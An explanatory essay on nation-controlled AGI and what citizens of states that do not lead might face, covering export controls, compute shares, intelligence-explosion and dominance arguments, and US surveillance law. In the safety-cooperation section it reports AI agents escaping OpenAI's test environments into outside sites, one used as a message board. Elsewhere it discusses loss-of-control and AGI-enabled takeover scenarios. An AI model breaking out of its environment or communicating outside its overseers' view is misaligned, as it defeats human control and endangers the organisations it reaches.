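# Nation-controlled AGI and the citizens of states that do not lead

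## What is nation-controlled AGI, and which states would not lead?

Nation-controlled AGI is artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose use one state controls through ownership, law or command over the companies that build it. In April 2025, a writer on the online forum LessWrong who was neither American nor Chinese asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* what life would be like "as a non-citizen in each system", meaning under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) or the US government (USG). Most people would be non-citizens under either government, since Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population and Chinese citizens about 17 percent.

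AGI means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all such work. Many leaders of companies that build frontier models (the most capable at a given time) believe that models will keep improving predictably as they grow and as developers add data and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Other researchers doubt it.

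The fastest route from AGI to superintelligence would be an intelligence explosion, rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) describes the safety worry that progress in this loop could outrun people's ability to keep control. A second worry, for governments, is that a state that enters the loop a few months ahead might come out too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A lead is called a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough that its holder could impose its will on all others, even if it chooses not to.

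The leading state is the one that controls the most capable AI. Only the United States and China have a realistic chance of leading, so both count as leading states while the race is open. Every other state is a non-leading state, whether ally, rival or neutral. Those with real economic, military or supply-chain weight, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, are usually called middle powers. If either the United States or China wins outright, the other becomes a non-leading state, and its citizens face the LessWrong writer's question too.

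### How a state controls AI that companies build

Companies build nearly all frontier AI. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 87 came from industry alone, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A government that wants to decide what such a model does, and for whom, can own it, regulate it, or take command of it in an emergency.

Ownership is the most direct route. The state builds the system itself, or owns enough of the company to direct it. People who favour this route often call for a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The American government is far from owning the most advanced AI today. It spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone. Five American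 companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) also held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. China's government is more of an investor. Its guidance funds, which seek a financial return and also serve the state's strategic aims, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, Stanford HAI reports. These investments give the state a stake in the industry, but not necessarily the power to direct a particular model.

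A government can regulate a company without owning it, for example by requiring it to test its models, report on them, or get a licence before selling them. The regulations that matter most to other countries are export controls, which limit what may leave the country and who may receive it. The United States has applied them to AI chips and to the parts and machines used to make them. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of Epoch AI's estimates. The figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei gets no foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States licensed the export of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make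 for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

China still obtains computing power despite these controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also notes that American rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent computing power in data centres outside China. Governments can cut access to a finished model more easily, because most of the strongest models run on servers the developer owns or rents, and foreign users reach them over the internet. In June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to block foreigners from two of its models.

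Emergency command means that in a war or crisis the state can order a company to serve the military first, stop a release or hand over its model. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets an American president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers, but it is unclear how far such powers would apply to a frontier AI company. The closest thing to a test is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Segal reads as an apparent attempt to punish the company, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. This looks more like pressure than command, since the Pentagon could hurt Anthropic but also depended on its product. Segal considers it unresolved whether firms or the state should govern AI.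 In China, a policy of military-civil fusion speeds the flow of AI and other civilian technologies to the armed forces.

Control comes in degrees, and neither government has full control now. But the June order shows that a state can decide who uses a model without owning any part of the company that made it.

### The distribution of AI capability in 2026

The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, and on most measures the United States is far ahead of China.

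| Measure | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Private investment in AI companies in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | about $46 billion, of which the United Kingdom $5.9 billion | Stanford HAI |

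The count of models is the weakest of these measures because it relies on a hand-picked list, where models can be included for their historical interest or citations as well as their performance. Time is a better measure of the gap at the top. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang puts the leading American developers six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, and Parrack describes a lead of a few months in research and development.

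The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's shares work out at about seven to one, the ratio Wang also gives, while Parrack puts it at nine to one. The gap is also growing. The American share of newly acquired computing power reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by performance, because it relies on weaker ones, according to the same report. Three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres are Chinese, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

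These figures understate China's investment because they leave out the guidance funds. But even the estimated $184 billion that those funds put into AI over more than two decades is less than American companies raised privately in 2025. China also trails in revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

On these numbers, the United States is more likely to lead than China. China could still lead, because it has stayed within months of the best American models with a small fraction of the computing power. But if AI research comes to depend mainly on how many AI systems a country can run as researchers at once, the gap in computing power will matter more than the months between the two countries' models. A lead by any third state looks very unlikely, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from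 the premise that no middle power acting alone can match either country.

### The states that would not lead

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (GZERO Media, 2026). *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) distinguishes middle powers that are deeply embedded in the frontier AI supply chain from those that are mainly exposed to AI's effects. Many other states have little influence of any kind.

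A few states hold parts of the chip supply chain that the leaders cannot quickly replace. An advanced AI chip needs a processor etched at the finest scale, very fast memory, and a packaging step that joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks all three as critical. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and also does the packaging. South Korean companies make most of the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan supplies equipment and materials that chip factories worldwide use. These positions can weaken. TSMC began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025, and each factory there slightly reduces US dependence on Taiwan.

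A larger group of states have money, talent or both, but no comparably important part of the supply chain. In 2025 the United Kingdom had more newly funded AI companies than China (172 against 161) but produced only one notable model. France, Canada, India and Israel each attracted roughly $4 billion in private investment. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head of population. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have capital and energy. The boundary of this group is rough, because most of these countries supply something. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and finds that most European countries hold several, concentrated in a few areas. A government does not necessarily control the elements its country holds. Swiss companies supply nine of them, but only one of the 137 has production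 or operations in Switzerland. A government in that position may have some say over a company's head office but very little over its factories.

Most states, including Kenya and Bangladesh, have neither a critical part nor much money or talent to bargain with. Many countries in South America, Africa, Southeast Asia and eastern Europe appear in Liu and Turobov's data in only one or two areas, if at all, and the activity on their territory is often foreign-owned. Vietnam hosts four elements, including a late stage of chip assembly and testing, but its own firms supply only one. People in these countries depend almost entirely on foreign companies and governments for access to frontier AI.

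Segal adds a reason the gaps could widen. If advanced models still need enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and can also speed up their own improvement, even the stronger middle powers may never catch up. These states hope to gain an advantage in some part of the technology, or to profit from adopting AI faster than others.

### What safety cooperation consists of

Some dangers of advanced AI reach people far from the country that built it. The most serious is loss of control, in which AI acts against human intentions and humans cannot stop it. Smaller failures have already crossed borders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's test environments. Parrack reports that they got into places including the AI platform Hugging Face, a German software wiki that they used as a message board, an Australian Medicare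 statistics portal and a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations.

Safety cooperation is joint action by states to reduce such risks. In its lightest form, governments test models together, or at least exchange methods and results, so that each learns of dangers the others find. With incident reporting, they also tell each other about failures that have already happened. Common standards go further by holding developers in different countries to the same rules on testing and security. The most demanding form is a verified limit, which is an agreed ceiling on development with a way to check that everyone respects it. Parrack uses the term "pacing" for running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that developers use for it. Pacing would be a limit of this kind if several states agreed to it.

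Proposals in 2026 for cooperation between the United States and China covered much of this range. Before talks that September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argued that any American slowdown requires matching restraint from China.

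The United States and China could not easily check a limit on frontier AI without help from some of the other 190 or so states, even if they are the only two countries that can build it. A limit that either of them rejected would be worth little. But to check one they both accepted, inspectors would need to know how much computing power each country has, and so where the chips went. The best public estimates rely on customs records and on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI takes the mismatch as a sign of smuggling, and it was found only because both countries' records were available to compare. Inspectors would also need to track rented computing power, since a ceiling that counted only machines in the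 United States and China would miss data centres elsewhere.

Non-leading states also matter to the lighter forms of cooperation. The German and Australian targets of OpenAI's agents could notice things that the developer had missed, and a reporting system that excluded their governments would lose that information. Common standards work better when a developer cannot escape them by moving to a country that has not agreed to them.

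Those governments will weigh any request for help against what they expect to happen to them if one state pulls ahead. How likely is a lead in AI to become dominance over every other state? How does the fear of dominance affect governments' willingness to cooperate, and what could reduce that fear?

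## Could a lead in AI become dominance over every other state?

For a lead in AI to become dominance, AI would have to take over most of the work of improving AI, and the leader's advantage would have to grow faster than others could copy its advances. The leader would then have to turn better AI into military or economic power that no other state could resist. Many people accept that AI could take over most of the work of improving AI but reject the claim that this would give one state such power.

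### How a lead could compound

An intelligence explosion could begin once AI does research as well as human researchers do. A developer with enough chips could then add researchers by running more copies of the AI.

Suppose a rival is six months behind when AI begins to speed up the leader's progress. If the leader's pace doubles, it achieves in those six months what used to take a year. The gap in capability widens even though the gap in time stays the same, because the rival speeds up only when its own AI reaches the level the leader's had six months earlier.

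In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to fit in a century of progress across technology in general. They conservatively project that it would grow 10 million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. The calculation allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. The margin shrinks if much research has to happen in sequence, because extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do. On one version of that assumption, they concede that the case for such a speed-up "no longer seems clear".

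New knowledge gives a state power only once it is turned into weapons, machines and goods. Human labour now limits how fast factories can multiply. If AI-controlled robots could do that labour, factories could build the parts for more robots and more factories. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. The estimate is based on the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from the others.

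### The first AGI project as a world government

In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, with power over everyone and no mandate from most of them.

Their argument starts with control of the project. If developers can make AI do what they intend, somebody has to decide whose intentions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would control its AGI and anything that AGI built. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the board would control superintelligence while everyone else still had much weaker AI. The board might then be able to raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could also give power away, for example by releasing its models, but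 nobody could force it to.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that whether a lead in AI becomes dominance depends on the speed, duration and concentration of progress. Speed matters because other states need time to notice and respond. Duration matters because, if progress soon slowed, the leader would have better AI but perhaps not enough of an advantage to overpower anyone. Concentration means how far the project can get without help from outsiders. They say that nobody can rule out, on present evidence, that an intelligence explosion would meet all three conditions, but they do not predict that it would. They describe the note as work in progress.

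MacAskill and Hadshar also think it matters who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more hard power and can take it over. No higher authority could take over a government, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until the leader shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares to a project under one government, partly because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian.

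Concentration looks like the hardest condition to satisfy today. An American project would still need Taiwanese processors, South Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines. A Chinese project would be easier to interrupt, since Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts China's exposure to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain at 2.7 times that of the United States. These dependencies restrict the supply of new chips, but they would do much less to stop an intelligence explosion that ran on chips the leader had already installed.

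### Dominance through growth alone

A state could also become dominant without threatening anyone, if its economy grew much faster than all the others. Suppose a state starts with 25 percent of world output, about the American share, and its economy doubles every year, as in the AI Frontiers estimate, while the rest of the world grows 3 percent a year.

At the start, the state produces one third as much as everyone else combined. That ratio multiplies by 2/1.03, or about 1.94, every year. To have 99 percent of world output, the state must produce 99 times as much as everyone else, so the ratio has to rise 297-fold. The time this takes is

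t = ln 297 / ln (2/1.03) ≈ 8.6 years.

The state passes 50 percent after about 20 months and 90 percent after five years. No other state gets poorer. By the end, the other economies are about 29 percent larger than at the start, but together they make up only 1 percent of the total.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them carries the result.

| Change to the example | Leader's share of world output |
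|---|---|
| No change | 99% after 8.6 years |
| The leader starts with 5% of world output | 99% after 11.4 years |
| The rest of the world grows 50% a year | 99% after 19.8 years |
| The leader grows only 10% a year | 99% after 87 years |
| The rest of the world also doubles yearly, starting two years late | levels off at 56% |
| The rest of the world also doubles yearly, starting five years late | levels off at 90% |

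The starting share makes little difference. The result depends on a very large gap in growth rates that lasts for more than eight years, which assumes that the technology behind the leader's growth does not spread. If other countries can use the same technology after two years, the leader's economy ends up very large, but its share is far below 99 percent.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson explores how one country could pull ahead even if every country has AGI. After AGI, an economy can spend its output on more AI labour, which produces more output, so growth could accelerate. In Davidson's simplest illustration, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A country with twice its neighbour's output therefore grows twice as fast, and the gap keeps widening without any further advantage in technology. Davidson acknowledges that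 most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade changes this result, because a country with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow the rest if the others traded with each other as a bloc with 75 percent. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Allies would then be on the winning side, though perhaps not permanently, because once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, the larger part of it could outgrow the smaller part.

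Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, simulated whether an early lead would fade or grow. Two economies compete, and one has a head start of between 3 and 24 months. Better AI leads to wider use, developers learn from that use, and the income pays for more hardware. Imitation and other forces pull the two economies back together. When hardware is plentiful, a lead can grow even without an intelligence explosion, provided that

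βρ > λ₁λ₂.

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens its use. λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which leads in technology and in use would fade without these effects.

The two economies converged in about 20 percent of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which is again 99 percent of their combined income.

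Sytsma drew the settings evenly from assumed ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities. The setting for how strongly a technological lead reinforces itself ran from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion. About five runs in eight therefore had an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps, and only about one in twenty of the other runs reached a gap that large. The simulation therefore gives little idea of how likely economic dominance is, but it suggests that extreme dominance within 20 years would be rare without an intelligence explosion.

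### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

The political scientist James Fearon makes the strongest case against military dominance in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so North Korea is quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's. Fearon argues that AGI would not change this, because even a state with a vastly larger economy and swarms of excellent drones would risk losing cities if it invaded a nuclear-armed state.

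To escape that risk, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike has to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. The defender can add decoys, move launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling a bomb into a port or releasing one from an underwater drone.

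Fearon admits that some imaginable powers would defeat these measures. If AGI could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons, there might be no defence. But he regards mass mind control as fanciful, and doubts that anyone can reason usefully about a superintelligence whose abilities nobody can define. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is a fair point about superintelligence, but it gives no reason to expect a disarming strike to work. Fearon has the better argument about any military technology that people can currently describe.

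Fearon's argument, however, mainly applies to states with nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from a state without them, and most states have none. Japan, Germany and South Korea have none of their own and rely mainly on American ones. If the United States leads in AI, their main deterrent belongs to the state they might need protection from. Nuclear weapons also don't stop another country from outgrowing everyone else or make it share its AI.

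### How quickly other states could catch up

Copying is easier than inventing, and Davidson considers this the most convincing objection to the economic argument. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. AI advances can spread to competitors in several ways. Just by announcing its o1 reasoning model, OpenAI made similar models much easier to build. Competitors can train their own models on the answers a model gives to paying customers. Spies and hackers can steal more, and anyone who obtains a chip or a robot can take it apart.

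Developers also publish the weights of some models, called open-weight models, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Costs are falling quickly too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that reaching a given benchmark score gets about 13 times cheaper each year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. The rate varies widely with the test, and earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

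This is good evidence that today's AI will soon be available to almost everyone, but it is weaker evidence against dominance, which depends on the gap between the best AI and what others have at the same time. A year-old model is nearly as good as the newest one if progress is slow, but it might be useless against the newest one during an intelligence explosion. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter told Davidson that leaks and spying happen at human speed and may not keep up with research that AI does. The commenter also expected that a state further into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack.

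Slow diffusion of technology has left very large gaps between countries before. Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. The gap widened even though the technology of the Industrial Revolution reached the whole world.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, and the government would have to block sales that make the country richer. It has already done this with export controls on chips and the June 2026 order to Anthropic, but keeping it up across a whole economy for years would be much harder. Davidson thinks a US-led bloc might manage it against authoritarian countries, as might a small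 group that had seized power at home.

### Bottlenecks and the owners of factories

Even better ideas need people to carry them out. Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly. People must still set up factories, agree on thousands of design details, and train an army to use the drones. They want different things and have information they do not share. Fearon expects the greatest military benefit to go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

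Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, even though they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Running a country and winning a war are among the most open-ended tasks.

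MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the physical part of this objection. Abundant AI labour could design far better experiments, direct people and later robots to run many more of them, and replace some with simulations. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could advance quickly even while drug trials slowed medicine. These answers work better for science than for politics, because better simulations do not resolve disagreements within a government, such as one between a ministry and its generals.

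The leading state's delay in putting AI to use helps the states behind it only if the technology reaches them while the leader is still struggling to use it. Their own ministries and generals can be slow to adopt it too.

Much of the money from AI might also go to countries that do not lead in it. A Forethought newsletter on middle powers predicts that superintelligence would make the United States economically dominant, producing perhaps 99 percent of world output, but explains how this might not happen. AI creates most of its value in combination with factories, workers, suppliers and specialist know-how, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies sell similar products, competition keeps their prices down and factory owners keep much of the gain.

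Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build robots in existing German factories, after which the robots could build the next generation there. Germany's gain depends on competition between AI companies, because a single company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the profit. American companies might also buy up the factories, or instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy the new technology. A country also needs factories to benefit, and Kenya and Bangladesh have much less industry to combine with American AI than Germany and Japan do.

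### Evidence that progress is accelerating

The best recent evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

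Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

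AI companies are also putting money back into computing power, much like the reinvestment in Sytsma's model. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

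These findings make the start of the argument hard to dismiss, because AI is already doing enough research to speed up its own development. But a doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion, in which the pace would keep rising. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and his co-authors would expect AI to do best. There is no sign so far that acceleration has put one country out of reach, since the leading Chinese developers are still months behind the American ones. Dominance over a nuclear-armed rival remains unlikely on this evidence, but it is a much more realistic prospect over states that have neither nuclear weapons nor anything the leader needs.

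### Why the fear matters even if dominance is unlikely

A government that put the chance of permanent subordination at one in twenty would still have reason to plan for it, just as governments plan for wars they do not expect. Waiting for better evidence is risky because countermeasures may stop working. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower that acted while the economic gap was small achieved much more than one that acted late, and late action generally did little once an intelligence explosion was under way.

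Other governments also know little about what is happening inside AI companies. METR had staff inside Anthropic and access to internal data, and it still could not tell whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Officials in Tokyo or Berlin know less than METR, and officials in Beijing have even less reason to trust an American company's reassurances.

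Karl Mueller argues, in the same RAND collection as Fearon, that in these conditions leaders' beliefs about AI can matter more than what AI can do. Even if a disarming first strike would never work, a government might act on the belief that its rival was close to being able to launch one. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries like this could make states quick to use force in a crisis and, in the extreme case, lead to a preventive attack. The leading states do little to calm such worries. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that other states will lose.

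Dominance also comes in degrees. If other countries catch up after two years in the growth example, the leader still ends up with 56 percent of world output, more than twice its original share. A state of that size that also supplied the most capable AI could dictate terms to most of the others, even though it would be far from a world government.

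## What could happen to the citizens of a state that does not lead?

A dominant state could harm people in other countries by controlling their governments or by treating them worse than its own citizens. The first harm is vassalage, in which a state keeps its parliament and its seat at the United Nations but relies on a stronger state's goodwill. The other is second-class status, in which people have fewer rights, less access or less say because of their nationality.

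Almost every country relies on foreign technology, so dependence alone does not make a state a vassal. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes AI sovereignty as a choice about which components a country should control and which dependencies it should accept. A vassal has lost that choice. Its government could still pass a law that the leading state disliked, but it could not risk the leading state's response.

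A state can lose its independence without its citizens being treated worse than those of the leading state, and citizens can be treated worse even if their state is independent. If Japan came to rely on American AI for its defence and hospitals, and therefore followed Washington on trade and foreign policy, it would be a vassal. Its citizens might still buy the same models as Americans at the same price, with the same legal protection for their data. China is not a vassal, but a Chinese citizen whose email is stored on an American server already has weaker protection against American intelligence agencies than an American has. A treaty that guaranteed a government's independence would therefore not give its citizens the right to use a model, and equal access for individuals would not make their governments less dependent.

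Citizens of a state that does not lead could lose access to AI, a share of the income it produces, protection from coercion, and a say in how the leading state uses it.

### Access to AI and the income from it

Losing access to the best AI would hurt people most where they compete with others who still have it. A Kenyan software firm using last year's model could lose customers to an American firm using this year's. The leading state can withhold access by nationality, as the United States did in June 2026, and companies can also cut off users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Open-weight models are less capable than the best models, but they offer some protection because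 nobody can take back a copy that a user has already downloaded.

Citizens of a state that does not lead could find income harder to secure. Most people now live on wages, which their own government can tax. If AI did most of the work, more of the income would go to the owners of AI, chips and factories, many of them in the leading state.

A country can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a substantial presence there. An AI company in California can serve a customer in Nairobi from a data centre in Texas. The US government can then tax the company's profits, while Kenya can tax the sale or charge a levy on the company's Kenyan revenue.

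Such levies can provoke retaliation. Canada enacted a 3 percent tax on the Canadian revenue of large digital companies, many of them American. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A country that also needed American AI would find it even harder to keep such a tax.

Foreigners who lost their jobs to AI would depend on aid, unless they owned shares in AI companies or had a legal claim to part of the proceeds. They have no right to aid and cannot vote out the politicians who cut it. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of the programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, within two months. Kenyans who lost their jobs to AI could not vote for a larger share of its profits, as Americans could, and would have to hope that Americans voted to give them one.

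The leader could make everyone else much richer at little cost to itself. If it had 99 percent of world output, as in the earlier growth example, giving away 1 percent of its output would nearly double the rest of the world's income. Giving away 0.2 percent, roughly the share of national income that the United States gave in aid in 2024, would add about a fifth. But most of humanity would then depend on a small item in another country's budget.

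### Surveillance and coercion across borders

A state that wants to threaten or punish people abroad first has to know what they are doing. AI makes this easier because it can read far more messages than human analysts. Foreigners already have much weaker protection against American surveillance than Americans do.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of people who are not US persons (roughly, citizens or permanent residents) and who they reasonably believe are abroad. American phone and internet companies must help. A special court approves the categories of information and the procedures once a year, but not individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 349,823 targets in 2025 in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), about 20 percent more than the year before.

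To target an American abroad, the US government has needed an individual court order under Section 703 or 704, which requires probable cause to believe that the person is an agent, officer or employee of a foreign power. A foreigner becomes a lawful target under Section 702 if an agency reasonably expects them to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence information. That could describe an engineer or a journalist whom nobody suspects of anything. In 2025 the government had 606 targets under the parts of the law that require probable cause, and 49 of them were US persons.

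Foreigners have some protection from US surveillance. ODNI points out that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, that agencies must explain each targeting decision in writing, and that they report mistakes to the court even when the target is a foreigner. Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, requires safeguards for personal information regardless of nationality. It also lets people in qualifying countries seek an independent review of their complaints. However, the US government decides which countries qualify, and a president can revoke the order without asking Congress.

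Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress arrives. Privacy advocates are holding out for a requirement that agencies get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. Agencies could still search foreigners' data without a warrant (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

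Foreigners might gain more protection if Congress did nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), once the current orders expire, the government would generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That protection would result from a deadlock over Americans' privacy, and it might not last. Two senior Republican senators have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

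Encryption helps protect people's messages because a company cannot hand over content it cannot read. It helps much less with AI, since a model normally has to read a question to answer it. As people abroad use American models for more of their work and private lives, American agencies will be able to demand more of what they write.

Nationality also affects how well people are protected against punishment. Congress allowed the military commissions at Guantánamo Bay to try only non-citizens. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, cutting them off from American banks and companies without a trial. Officials currently have to pick such targets one at a time, but with capable AI a government could monitor millions of people and penalise them automatically.

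Chinese law distinguishes less between citizens and foreigners, but this does not make foreigners safer. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and neither citizens nor foreigners can challenge that work in an independent court.

### Anthropic's refusal and who has a say

In a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. On 26 February, Amodei refused to allow two uses, "mass domestic surveillance" and fully autonomous weapons. The limit on surveillance was only domestic, so it did not cover people in other countries.

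The refusal did not cover people abroad, though the word "domestic" might protect foreigners who live in the United States as well as Americans. Amodei's statement explicitly supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". He warns that AI could assemble scattered data into a complete picture of any person's life, but his example is about Americans, whose movement and web browsing records the government can buy from data companies without a warrant.

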